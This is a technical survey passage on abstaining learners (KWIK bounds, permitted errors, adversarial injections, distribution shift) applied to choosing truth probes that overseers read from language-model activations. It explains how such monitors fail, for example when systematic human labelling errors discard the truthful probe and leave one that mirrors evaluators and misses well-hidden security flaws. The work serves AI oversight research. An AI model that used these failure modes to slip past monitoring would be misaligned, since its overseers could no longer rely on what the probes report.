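With noisy labels, the number of labels needed for k components is of order (k/ε²) ln(k/δ). For eight probes that is about 4,000, ignoring constant factors, compared with seven when labels are exact. In *The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning*, Diuk, Li and Leffler study the same task, in which a learner has k forecasters and doesn't know which to believe. They prove an upper bound on the number of labels and a matching lower bound, so no method can substantially reduce the worst case.

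The scores protect the right probe from random labelling mistakes, but not from consistent ones. In Taylor's version, y is the probability that a human would label an image as a cat. If people also supply the labels for statements, the right hypothesis in the KWIK sense is the one that predicts what people will say. Suppose an evaluator always marks statements like number 7 as false because the flaws are too well hidden to find. If T outputs 0.99 for them and H outputs 0.01, each label adds 0.98 to T's score and almost nothing to H's. The learner discards T after seven labels.

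### Linear functions with noisy labels

Overseers might want to combine several probes into a single probability by giving each a weight, rather than choosing one probe. If the right probability is a linear function of the probes' outputs, this is the navigation problem with noisy labels. Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009) give a KWIK learner for it in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*.

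Their learner estimates the weights by least squares, with a slight pull towards zero. It keeps a matrix Q that records how well past questions cover each direction. Q starts as the identity matrix and shrinks in the direction of every question that gets a label. For a new question x, the learner answers if the vector Qx is shorter than a threshold α and abstains otherwise. For example, if the same x of length 1 keeps coming up, Qx has length 1/(t + 1) after t labels. With α = 0.01, the learner abstains 100 times and then answers.

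The trace of Q, the sum of its diagonal entries, starts at d and stays positive, and each abstention lowers it by at least α²/2. The learner therefore abstains fewer than 2d/α² times, whatever the questions are. For a fixed α, this bound grows in proportion to d, whereas an earlier bound that Li and colleagues quote grows like d³.

However, the proof guarantees reliable answers only when the threshold α is very small. For ε = 0.1 and labels of 0 or 1, α must be below 0.000625, so even with only five probes the guarantee allows more than 25 million abstentions. Walsh and colleagues used a threshold of 1.0 in their experiments, where an agent had to learn the rewards in a simulated stock market. The agent learned faster than one that used the earlier KWIK method for linear regression, but the proof doesn't cover a threshold that high.

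## Allowing a few errors to reduce abstentions

With 1,024 candidates, a KWIK learner may have to abstain 1,023 times. Sayedi and colleagues show that a learner that may make a single error needs only about 45 abstentions. In general, K candidates and k permitted errors require at most

(k + 1) · K^(1/(k+1))

abstentions. As before, an adversary picks the questions and one candidate is right about all of them. But the learner now sees the correct label after every question, including the ones it answers.

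### Following the majority when few survivors dissent

For one permitted error, the learner follows these rules.

1. If the survivors disagree and fewer than √K of them are in the minority, give the majority's answer.
2. If the minority is larger than that, abstain.
3. After each label, discard the survivors that it contradicts.
4. After an error, switch to the enumeration algorithm.

Before its error, the learner abstains only when each side has at least √K candidates. The label then eliminates one side, so the learner can abstain at most √K times before the error. When the learner makes its error, only the minority survives, which leaves fewer than √K candidates. The enumeration algorithm therefore abstains fewer than √K times from then on. In total, the learner abstains at most 2√K times, or 64 times for 1,024 candidates.

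For eight candidates, √K is about 2.8, so the learner abstains only if the minority has at least three members. The formula gives 5.7 abstentions, but a direct count gives two. The first abstention leaves at most five survivors, so any minority after that has at most two members, and the learner answers every question until it makes its error. The error leaves at most two survivors, and one more abstention separates them.

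With eight candidates and two permitted errors, the learner needs at most one abstention, because it can follow the majority until its second error, after which at most two candidates remain. With three permitted errors, it can follow the majority throughout and never abstain.

If k is larger than 1, the learner abstains only when the minority exceeds K^(k/(k+1)), and it recalculates this threshold after each error from the remaining candidates and permitted errors. With 1,024 candidates and four permitted errors, the threshold starts at 256. Each abstention eliminates more than 256 candidates, so there are at most four before the first error. That error leaves at most 256 candidates, so the threshold falls to at most 64, then to at most 16 and 4 after the next two errors. The four errors divide the process into five stages with at most four abstentions each, for a total of at most 20.

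### The egg-dropping puzzle

Sayedi and colleagues point out that this is closely related to a well-known puzzle. *The Egg-Drop Numbers* (Boardman, 2004) discusses a version in which someone has two identical eggs and wants to find the lowest floor of a 36-floor building from which an egg breaks. An egg that survives a drop is undamaged and can be dropped again. How many drops are enough in the worst case?

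With one egg, the only safe method is to go up one floor at a time. With two, the first egg can skip floors until it breaks, and the second can then test the floors skipped just before the break, one by one. For a building with 100 floors, Gasarch, in *Egg Problems*, starts by dropping the first egg from every tenth floor, which takes up to 19 drops. The search ends quickly if the egg breaks early but takes much longer if it breaks late. Starting with a larger gap and shrinking it by one floor each time evens out the two cases and lowers the worst case to 14 drops. For n floors, this change reduces the worst case from about 2√n to about √(2n).

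The gap between floors corresponds to the minority. If an egg breaks, the search narrows to the gap, just as an error narrows the learner's candidates to the minority. If the egg survives, the gap is ruled out, just as an abstention rules out at least as many candidates as the minority contains. A learner allowed k errors is like someone with k + 1 eggs. Sayedi and colleagues therefore get the same improvement by adjusting the threshold after every question. The bound becomes √(2K), which is about 45 for 1,024 candidates and 4 for eight.

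### The extended Littlestone dimension

These bounds hold for every list of K candidates, so they can be much too high for a particular list. Zhang and Chaudhuri use a tree that describes the adversary's plan to define a bound that is exact for any set of hypotheses.

Each branching point in the tree is a question, with one branch for the label "true" and one for "false". If the learner answers, the adversary reveals the opposite label, and play follows a *solid edge*. If the learner abstains, the adversary reveals the label the plan specifies for that question, and play follows a *dashed edge*. Every path ends at a hypothesis that fits all the labels along it, so the adversary never breaks realizability. The number of solid edges on a path is the number of errors the learner makes, and the path's length is the total number of errors and abstentions.

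A tree is *(k, m)-difficult* if every path from the root to an end with at most k solid edges has length at least m. The *extended Littlestone dimension*, ELdim(F, k), is the largest m for which the set F has such a tree. (The ordinary Littlestone dimension is the number of errors an adversary can force when the learner may not abstain.)

Zhang and Chaudhuri illustrate this with four thresholds, where hᵢ marks a number as true if it is at most i.

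| Question | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | false | true | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | true |
| 4 | false | false | false | true |

If the learner must not make any errors, the adversary asks about 2, 3 and 4 in turn and reveals "true" each time. Each label eliminates one hypothesis, so the learner abstains three times, and ELdim is 3.

With one permitted error, that plan gives the adversary only one round, because the learner answers "true" about 2, and if this is wrong, only h₁ is left. The adversary does better to start with 3, which splits the hypotheses two against two. Two hypotheses then remain whether the learner answers wrongly or abstains. If it answered wrongly, it has no permitted errors left and has to abstain once, and if it abstained, the adversary can force one more error or abstention. Either way there are two rounds, so ELdim is 2. A second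 permitted error doesn't lower it.

The optimal learner looks ahead in this game. It answers when the survivors agree, and it abstains when they disagree and it has no permitted errors left. Otherwise, it compares three numbers:

- for the answer "true", the ELdim of the survivors that say "false", with k − 1 permitted errors
- for the answer "false", the ELdim of the survivors that say "true", with k − 1 permitted errors
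- for ⊥, the larger of the two groups' ELdims, with k permitted errors

It then takes the action with the smallest number. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that no deterministic learner can guarantee a lower total of errors and abstentions.

In the running example, the learner starts with eight probes, one permitted error and no labels. On statement 1, about copper, only N dissents. If the answer "false" were wrong, only N would survive, so that answer has the number 0 and the learner gives it. On statement 7, about the program, a wrong answer in either direction would leave four probes and no permitted errors, which could lead to three abstentions. Abstaining also leaves four probes but keeps the permitted error. Any remaining disagreement among those four has a single dissenter, so the learner can follow the majority, and an error would leave only the right probe. The number for ⊥ is therefore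 1, and the learner abstains. In the worst case it abstains once and makes one error, instead of abstaining seven times.

For any K hypotheses, Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that ELdim is at most the largest t for which

(t choose 0) + (t choose 1) + … + (t choose k + 1) ≤ K.

Apart from the first term, this is Boardman's formula for the number of floors that t drops and k + 1 eggs can cover. A list of K cut-offs on a line reaches the bound exactly.

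| Permitted errors | Errors plus abstentions, K = 8 | Errors plus abstentions, K = 1,024 | Abstentions by Sayedi and colleagues' general formula, K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3 | 44 | 64 |
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 30 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 20 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first error or two. (Zhang and Chaudhuri also study sets in which no hypothesis is exactly right, and Goel and colleagues study sequences that mix random and adversarial questions. Later sections cover both.)

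### Combinations of probes

Allowing errors can reduce abstentions much more when the hypotheses are combinations of probes. In the earlier example with 40 probes, a statement is true exactly when every probe in some unknown subset marks it true, and a learner that never errs may have to abstain more than a million times. Sayedi and colleagues give an algorithm for the mirror image of this problem. Adapted to this example, it sorts the probes into relevant, irrelevant and undecided.

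If a relevant probe marks a statement false, the learner answers "false". If no probe marks it false, or only irrelevant ones do, the learner answers "true". If no relevant probe marks it false but exactly one undecided probe does, the learner abstains, and the label then shows whether that probe is relevant. If two or more undecided probes do, the learner answers "false", and if this is wrong, all of them are irrelevant. Each abstention classifies one probe and each error at least two, so the number of abstentions plus twice the number of errors is at most 40.

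Permitting errors doesn't help with every set of hypotheses. If a cut-off can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, ELdim is infinite for every k, because the adversary can keep halving the range of possible cut-offs. For flat boundaries through the origin, Sayedi and colleagues get a finite bound by assuming a *margin*: every question, scaled to length 1, is at least a distance γ from the correct boundary. The number of abstentions is then of order R^(1/k) · ln R, where R = (1 + √d/γ)^d. With the outputs of five probes (d = 5), γ = 0.1 and five permitted errors, this is about 370, ignoring constants. With 4,096 activation dimensions (d = 4,096) and the same γ, it is about 17 million even with 4,096 permitted errors.

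### How much harm an error can do

These theorems limit the number of errors but not the harm that each one does. An error about whether bats are blind hardly matters, while an error about the program's security flaw could do great harm. The adversary chooses the questions, so overseers should assume that the learner will make its permitted errors where they do the most damage. Following a large majority of the candidates does not prevent such errors, because the only candidate that disagrees may be T.

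A fixed limit on errors is still much safer than a low error rate. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning guarantees assume the learner can recover from any mistake, and only require the average loss per question to approach zero. Suppose a learner makes 1,000 errors in a million questions, and each error has an independent 1% chance of causing irreparable harm. The error rate is only 0.1%, but the chance of avoiding irreparable harm is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, compared with 99% if the learner makes only one error.

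Plaut and colleagues want the learner's total chance of catastrophe to approach that of a mentor whom it can ask for help. They prove that this is impossible in general, because in the worst case a learner that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The goal is achievable if the mentor's policy comes from a set that is learnable in the ordinary sense, for example one with a finite Littlestone dimension, and if copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the current one.

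The condition about similar situations limits the harm of an error, which counting errors can't do. The condition seems hard to meet for statements like number 7, because changing one character of a program can create a security flaw. But Plaut and colleagues allow any representation of the situation, so similar situations don't need to have similar text.

Sometimes only one kind of error is serious. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study verifiers that check a language model's reasoning step by step. If a verifier accepts a wrong step, the model builds on it, but if it rejects a correct step, the model can try again. They therefore limit only the number of wrong acceptances, and adapt the mistake tree to find the smallest total number of errors a learner can guarantee.

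With n possible verifiers and no wrong acceptances, the worst case is again n − 1 errors, all wrong rejections. In one example, allowing a single wrong acceptance reduces the worst case to one error. Overseers could treat security flaws the same way by having the learner report a flaw whenever any surviving probe detects one. It would never miss a flaw or abstain, and it would raise at most K − 1 false alarms if someone caught each one and gave the learner the correct label.

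### Errors that nobody discovers

An error eliminates candidates only if the learner finds out about it. Suppose the overseers in the running example have used five trusted labels, so that T, H and D survive. On statement 7, H and D outvote T, and a learner with one permitted error answers "false". The correct label would eliminate H and D, but without it all three probes survive. The learner can then give the same wrong answer about every program with a well-hidden flaw.

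If labels come only after abstentions, as in KWIK learning, permitting errors doesn't reduce the worst case of K − 1 abstentions. The adversary picks a question on which one remaining candidate differs from the rest and keeps repeating it. The learner can give each answer at most k times, because either answer might be wrong every time. It then has to abstain, and the label eliminates only that candidate. The adversary can do this until one candidate is left.

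In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) study a learner that sees the correct label only when it abstains. When the surviving candidates disagree, the learner abstains with a small probability p, as a random check for errors, and otherwise gives one of their answers. A flawed candidate therefore gives about 1/p wrong answers, on average, before a check catches it.

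Over T questions, this leads to errors of order K/p, apart from a logarithmic factor, and about pT more abstentions than the best error-free candidate. Setting p to √(K/T) makes the two roughly equal. With eight candidates and a million questions, each is about 2,800, ignoring constants and logarithms. Gangrade and colleagues prove that if errors grow like T^μ, the extra abstentions must grow at least as fast as T^(1−μ) for any learner.

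The method is designed for candidates that may themselves abstain, and for cases where no candidate can answer everything correctly. If all eight probes always answer and one of them is always right, the enumeration algorithm is clearly better.

### Putting a price on abstention

Overseers can also set penalties for errors and abstentions instead of limiting the number of errors. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) set a penalty of 1 for an error and c for an abstention, and their learner receives the label only when it answers. Each candidate has its own rule for when to abstain, and none has to be perfect. Over T questions, the learner's expected total penalty exceeds that of the best of K candidates by at most √(2(c² + 1) T ln K). With eight candidates, a million questions and c = 0.2, this bound is about 2,080.

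When the learner sees every label, its extra loss need not grow with the number of questions. In *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020) prove that with K candidates and a loss of c per abstention, the extra loss is of order ln K/(1 − 2c) for any c below 1/2. For eight candidates and c = 0.4, that is about 10, ignoring constants, compared with about 1,440 for a million questions if the learner may not abstain. The advantage disappears as c approaches 1/2, because a coin toss also has an average loss of 1/2.

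If one candidate is always right and the learner sees every label, the earlier counts show when permitting an error is worthwhile. With eight candidates, the worst case is seven abstentions if no errors are permitted, or two abstentions and one error if one error is permitted. Never guessing is therefore better if an error is more than five times as bad as an abstention. With 1,024 candidates, the worst case is 1,023 abstentions without errors, or at most 43 abstentions and one error. Never guessing is then better only if an error is about 980 times as bad as an abstention. With a list as short as Burns had in mind, permitting an error saves at most five abstentions, which is too few to justify an error that could be about a security flaw.

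## Questions that differ from the labelled ones

Overseers can label statements about copper and bats but want help with questions about programs and alloys. Some of the guarantees described so far still hold when later questions differ from the labelled ones, but others fail completely.

Under realizability, a unanimous answer is still correct on questions that differ from the labelled ones, because the two-line proof applies to each question separately and doesn't depend on where it came from. But coverage does depend on the source of the questions. Suppose the overseers label 200 randomly chosen checkable statements. By Theorem 8, the learner with eight probes then answers at least 96% of other checkable statements. Now suppose someone gives it 1,000 programs, each with a security flaw that a typical evaluator would miss, and asks whether each program has a security flaw. T outputs "true"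 every time and H outputs "false". Both are still in the version space because they agree on every checkable statement, so the learner abstains on all 1,000 questions and its coverage is 0%.

A learner that picks one surviving hypothesis and always answers could do worse. If it picked H, it would be right about every checkable statement but wrong about all 1,000 programs, and the overseers would get no warning.

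| Guarantee | Assumption about the questions | Does it hold for the programs? |
|---|---|---|
| A unanimous answer is correct | none | yes |
| Coverage bounds from K, the disagreement coefficient or the star number | later questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones | no |
| At most K − 1 abstentions in total (KWIK) | none | yes, if a correct label follows every abstention |
| At most k errors, with fewer abstentions | none | yes, if a correct label follows every question |

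The star number gives a bound that holds for every distribution, but the labelled and later questions must still come from the same distribution. Under KWIK's rules, a correct label for the first program would eliminate H, and the learner would answer correctly about the other 999.

Coverage falls gradually if the two kinds of question overlap. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) uses P for the distribution of the labelled questions and Q for that of the later ones. It shows that if no question is more than Λ times as common under Q as under P, the abstention rate under Q is at most Λ times the rate under P. Suppose the overseers also manage to get trusted labels for some hard statements, and these make up 5% of the distribution from which they draw their 200 labels. Theorem 8 limits abstentions to 4.3% of that mixture. If all later questions are hard, each is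 20 times as common as before, and the limit rises to 85%. The learner would probably abstain much less often than that, since a single hard label on which H is wrong eliminates H. If the later questions never occur under P, no finite Λ meets the condition, and the result gives no useful limit.

### Using unlabelled test questions

Goldwasser and colleagues wanted guarantees for arbitrary test questions and for infinite sets of hypotheses, such as intervals, where a learner that answers only when all consistent hypotheses agree can end up abstaining almost always. Their learner receives n labelled questions from P and a batch of n unlabelled test questions. An adversary may choose the batch after inspecting the learner's trained classifier. The learner must make few errors on the batch and abstain on few questions from P. No theorem could limit abstentions on the batch, because the adversary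 could fill it with questions unlike any of the labelled ones.

The learner needs to see the whole batch because an adversary who finds one question it gets wrong can repeat that question. A learner that considers each question separately will get every copy wrong, but one that sees the whole batch can easily notice many similar questions that are unlike any labelled ones.

Intervals on a line show how this helps. Suppose every labelled question is false. The correct interval then lies in a single gap between neighbouring labelled questions, but it could be any of the gaps. The learner abstains in every gap that contains more than k test questions and answers "false" elsewhere, so it makes at most k errors, however the adversary chose the questions.

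The general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Choose any hypothesis h that fits all the labels.
2. Look for another hypothesis that also fits all the labels but differs from h on more than a fraction ε of the test batch, counting only questions the learner would still answer.
3. If there is one, abstain wherever the two differ, and repeat step 2.
4. If there is none, answer the remaining questions with h.

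The right hypothesis fits all the labels, so if h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, step 2 would have found a hypothesis that disagreed with h. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. No round makes the learner abstain on a labelled question, which is why it rarely abstains on new questions from P.

When only T and H survive, Rejectron follows the unanimity rule, with an exception for rare disagreements. Suppose h is H. If T and H differ on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the learner abstains on all the statements where they differ. Otherwise, it gives H's wrong answers. For example, if a batch of 10,000 ordinary statements also included one about a program with a hidden flaw, the learner would wrongly answer "false" to that one. This exception seems bad for oversight, where catching one such program may be the reason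 for having a probe.

The guarantee also needs many labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, both the error rate on the batch and the abstention rate on unmodified questions from P are at most

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ),

where d is the VC dimension of the set of hypotheses. The set of all linear classifiers on the outputs of five probes has d = 6. At δ = 0.05, ε is then 13% for 10,000 labels and 74% for 200. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets no learner can do better than order √(d/n), whereas learning without a change of distribution needs only order d/n. Label noise makes matters worse. If the best hypothesis is wrong on 1% of both kinds of question, no learner can guarantee to keep both rates below about 3.5%.

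A much simpler version worked well in experiments with handwritten letters. The adversary took one misclassified image of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of it, each with one pixel slightly changed. An existing abstaining classifier, which ignored the unlabelled batch, failed on these copies. The simpler version trained a second classifier to distinguish training images from test images, and abstained when this classifier assigned an image to the test set with high confidence. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and few needless abstentions.

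### Questions inserted into a random stream

A learner may have to answer each question as it arrives, without seeing a batch. In 2023 Goel and colleagues proposed a model for this case that lies between random and adversarial questions. (In the formulas below, T is the number of questions and not the probe.)

1. At the start, the adversary fixes a distribution and the right hypothesis.
2. In each round, the adversary either inserts a question of its choice or lets nature draw one from the distribution. It decides before seeing what nature would draw.
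3. The learner answers or abstains. Nobody tells it, then or later, whether the adversary inserted the question.
4. The learner sees the correct label.

Every wrong answer counts against the learner, but an abstention counts only if the question was drawn at random. The adversary may insert any number of questions. Goel and colleagues had in mind a doctor who sees unfamiliar symptoms, or a self-driving car that hands control to the driver in weather it wasn't trained for.

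When the hypotheses are cut-offs on a line, an adversary in KWIK learning can keep asking about the middle of the remaining gap and make the learner abstain forever. Here those abstentions are free, and each label narrows the gap. By the counting argument used earlier for CAL, the n-th random draw falls in the gap with probability at most 2/n, and inserted questions can only lower that probability. The unanimity rule therefore makes no errors and, on average, at most about 2 log T counted abstentions in T questions, or 28 in a million, which is the same bound as when every question is random.

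The same rule fails for intervals, because a very short one could be anywhere until a "true" label arrives. Goel and colleagues suggest looking at the nearest labelled questions on either side, giving their label if they agree and abstaining if they differ. For a single interval this causes at most one error, because the error reveals where the interval is. The number of counted abstentions grows only like log T.

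### A learner that knows the distribution

For a general set of VC dimension d, the first results assumed that the learner knows the distribution of the random draws. Goel and colleagues bounded the errors at order d² log T and the counted abstentions at 6d. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, November 2026) reduced these bounds to order d log T errors and an average of at most two counted abstentions.

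Their learner measures how much is still open with the sum

Θ(V) = 1 + β·ρ₁(V) + β²·ρ₂(V) + … + β^d·ρ_d(V),

where ρ_k(V) is the probability that the hypotheses in V can answer k random questions in every possible combination, and β is a number the designer chooses. For each new question, the learner works out what Θ would become after the label "true" and after the label "false". If both values are above three quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger value.

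For cut-offs, Θ is 1 + βg, where g is the probability that a random question falls in the gap. A new question divides the gap into parts with probabilities a and b. The learner abstains only if 1 + βa and 1 + βb are both above ¾(1 + βg). Since a + b = g, adding the two conditions gives βg < 1. The learner therefore keeps answering until g falls below 1/β, and a question that lands in a gap that small is very probably an insertion.

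An error leaves Θ at no more than three quarters of its previous value. Since Θ starts at (1 + β)^d or less and never drops below 1, the learner makes at most d · ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) errors. For β = T = 1,000,000, that is 48 errors for cut-offs and 288 for linear classifiers on five probes. (For cut-offs, the unanimity rule looks like the better bargain, with 28 abstentions and no errors.)

Overseers might have a large log of the questions people ask without knowing the distribution those questions come from. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* notes that estimating the required probabilities by naive sampling could take on the order of T raised to a multiple of d samples.

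### When the distribution is unknown

Without that knowledge, Goel and colleagues gave bounds of about √T for two special cases, sets of VC dimension 1 and axis-aligned boxes. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, corrected some inaccuracies in their proofs and gave the first analysis with noisy labels, which covered cut-offs. It remained unclear whether a better learner could come close to log T.

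*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* answered this in February 2026 by proving that √T is unavoidable, even at VC dimension 1. The proof uses a tree in which each hypothesis marks the points on one path from the root as true. If there are a million questions, the adversary divides them into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. The questions in each block are about randomly chosen children of one point on the correct path, and only one of that point's roughly 1,000 children is true. The questions in the next block are about the children of that true child, so earlier labels don't help. The questions in one secretly chosen block are random draws and the adversary inserted the rest, but all the blocks look alike.

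An abstention then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting. Until the true child appears, answering "false" about a new child has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and answering "true" is nearly always wrong. Whatever the learner does, the expected number of errors and counted abstentions over a million questions is on the order of 1,000. A learner that knew the distribution would recognize the random block and could answer "false" there, making at most one error, and abstain in the other blocks, where abstentions don't count.

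The same work gives a bound of about T^(2/3) for half-planes, which are linear classifiers in two dimensions. Earlier research had shown that a learner can't reliably learn half-planes if it must always answer and an adversary may add training examples, even correctly labelled ones.

Also in February, Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every set with a finite VC dimension. Their method runs a separate learner for each guess about which earlier questions were random draws, and combines the learners' outputs. One guess is right, but there are too many guesses to run the method in practice. For any α between 0 and 1/3, the method makes at most order T^(3α) errors and, ignoring other factors, order T^(1−α) counted abstentions. They also proved that for any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces an average of at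 least T^α/32 errors or at least T^(1−α)/2 counted abstentions. With T = 1,000,000 questions and α = 1/3, that is an average of at least three errors or 5,000 counted abstentions.

Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap in November with a learner that makes order T^α errors and d · T^(1−α) counted abstentions, and with a matching lower bound for every d. They adapt Θ to the questions already seen. Their learner searches for groups of past questions that could take any combination of labels if it deleted that group's labels and kept all the others. It gives each group a weight and adds up the weights.

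Dividing this sum by the total number of groups would estimate a probability, but an adversary could lower the estimate by inserting copies of one labelled question, which would add to the total but not to the sum. The learner therefore uses the undivided sum.

Choosing β to balance the two quantities makes each of order √(dT). For linear classifiers on five probes and a million questions, the explicit bound is about 16,700 errors, compared with 288 when the learner knows the distribution.

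These rates assume an adversary that fixes its insertions in advance. Overseers who choose follow-up questions after reading the learner's answers behave more like an *adaptive* adversary. For linear classifiers in p dimensions, Blanchard and colleagues prove nearly the same dependence on T against adaptive adversaries, but with an additional p⁵ · log⁵ T errors. For p = 5 and a million questions, this term alone is over a billion, ignoring constants. That is more errors than there are questions, so the bound guarantees nothing at that scale.

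### When labels come only after an answer

Both 2026 papers that cover every finite VC dimension also study *censored* feedback, in which the learner sees the label only if it answers. This is the reverse of KWIK learning, where the learner sees the label only after it abstains.

Storing whatever labels arrive and proceeding as before fails because the learner chose which questions to answer, so the stored questions no longer represent the random draws. Blanchard and colleagues' learner stores every question without its label. It uses a label only when its answer was wrong, to discard the hypotheses that made the same mistake, and it periodically restores the full set of hypotheses. Against an adversary that fixes its insertions in advance, the rates match those with full feedback, apart from constant factors and an extra term of order d · log³ T in the abstentions.

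With censored feedback, nobody has to label the questions on which the learner abstained, which are the ones overseers have most trouble labelling. But someone still has to discover every wrong answer. If the learner wrongly says that a program has no security flaw, the overseers may get the correct label only when somebody exploits the flaw, or never.

### Should abstaining on unusual questions be free?

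Blanchard and colleagues motivate free abstention with a processor that predicts which branch of a program will run next and starts on it early. If the processor abstains, it waits for the condition to resolve, as it would without prediction. Abstention is free in the same sense for overseers, who still have their own judgement when the probes give no answer, but they wanted the probes for the cases where that judgement fails.

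Suppose the random draws are checkable statements and the insertions are programs with flaws so well hidden that nobody can supply the label. Once T and H are the only hypotheses left, the unanimity rule scores perfectly on Goel and colleagues' measure, because it makes no errors and abstains on no random draw. But it never answers a question about one of these programs.

The overseers could instead include the programs among the random draws, so that abstaining on them counts against the learner. The theorems then limit those abstentions, but only if the learner sees labels for programs, which this change doesn't provide.

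With eight fixed probes, there is also no reason to accept the 288 or 16,700 errors that the bounds allow. Given the same labels, the unanimity rule makes no errors and abstains at most seven times, including on inserted questions. The newer results are useful for long lists of probes and for infinite sets, such as combinations of probes.

Heinzler notes that the learner can't calculate its own score, because nobody tells it which questions the adversary inserted. But overseers who know which questions matter to them can measure coverage on those separately. After six labels in the running example, coverage is 78% over all nine statements, but 100% on the six that people can check and 33% on the three they can't.

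## The assumption that one candidate is exactly right

A unanimous answer is guaranteed to be correct only if the right hypothesis is among the survivors. That hypothesis can be missing because a wrong label eliminated it or because it was never a candidate. The remaining candidates can then agree on a wrong answer, as eight probes would if they all tracked the same popular misconception.

### When one label in a hundred is wrong

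Suppose T is right about everything, but each trusted label has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. T survives 200 labels only if all of them are correct, which has a probability of 0.99^200, or about 0.13. So the overseers discard a perfect probe in about 87% of cases.

The overseers will usually notice an accidental labeling error. If each of the six quirks people can catch again affects a separate 2% of checkable statements, an error on one of the other 88% contradicts every candidate. No candidates survive, so the overseers learn that something has gone wrong. An error on one of the 12% that the quirks affect leaves one flawed probe, which has less than a 2% chance of matching the other 199 labels.

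Errors that people make for a reason are much harder to notice. Suppose T and H have survived the six labels in the running example, and the overseers ask an expert about statement 7. The expert studies the program, finds no flaw and labels the statement "false". That label eliminates T and, as with the mislabelled statement about Pluto, leaves only one survivor, so the learner never abstains again. It outputs "false" for the program and "true" for the alloy, and both answers are wrong. H fits all seven trusted labels, so the overseers have good reason to treat its answers as knowledge. More labels from the same expert wouldn't expose the problem, because H matches what such an expert would say.

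A learner that requests labels only when survivors disagree needs at most seven for eight candidates, and with an error rate of 1%, there is a 93% chance that all seven are correct. But a wrong label does more damage here, because each of these questions has survivors on both sides. A wrong label eliminates T and always leaves another candidate, so the overseers never see an empty list. An error rate of 1% is also optimistic for questions on which T and H disagree, since people tend to get those wrong.

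### When the best probe is right 95% of the time

Suppose that every label is correct, but the best candidate is wrong about a random 5% of checkable statements. It has a 49% chance of surviving 14 labels, a 5% chance of surviving 59, and about 1 chance in 28,500 of surviving 200. If the other candidates are no better, the overseers end up discarding all of them, including a probe that would have been right 95% of the time.

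With only a few labels, several such probes may survive. Requiring them to agree then helps more if they make different errors. Two probes that are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 90.5% of questions and are wrong on about 0.3% of those. If their errors coincide, they agree on everything and are wrong on 5%. Probes that read the same activations probably share many errors.

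One reason is that a probe can only read what the model has computed. If the model has not computed whether the alloy will last, no direction in its activations will encode the answer. The assumption that T is always right in the running example is therefore an assumption about the model as well as the probe.

No probe can be right about every English sentence. Jansma shows this in *Truth is not a direction* with an argument adapted from Alfred Tarski, using the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is false if the probe marks it true, and true if the probe marks it false. A fixed probe's output is a matter of fact, so other candidates can get this sentence right, and anyone who knew about T could eliminate it with one such question and a correct label. Overseers can avoid this by excluding statements about the probes. The ordinary errors of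 real probes are a bigger problem. Jansma's small probe, on the model Qwen3.5-4B, correctly labeled 94% of 36 simple test sentences.

### Negation and layers

A linear probe could come close to being exactly right only if the model represented truth along the same direction for many kinds of statement. Researchers usually check this by training a probe on one kind of statement and testing it on another. Many report the result as an *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

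A probe with an AUROC of 1 can still be an incorrect hypothesis, because its cut-off can be in the wrong place. If a probe gives every true statement a score of 0.4 and every false one a score of 0.1, its AUROC is 1, but a cut-off of 0.5 labels every statement false.

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report some of the results most favourable to a shared direction. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned version of that model. Bao and colleagues concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights as a control, probes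 that had scored 1.0 on one topic fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes had been detecting something the model had learned.

However, any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success, which is a very weak standard for a learner that discards a candidate at its first error. A practical test in the same work better indicates the error rate. Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions, and 55.3% of its answers were correct. A probe trained on plain statements accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that the probe judged about 67% of all answers correctly, so it would have a 2% chance of surviving ten trusted labels.

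Bao and colleagues also acknowledge that such probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. In the running example's terms, their data can't distinguish T from H.

Some failures on negation may come from the layer that the probe reads. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* reports tests of probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onward. On negated sentences, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so it behaved like candidate N in the running example, which ignores the word "not". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well.

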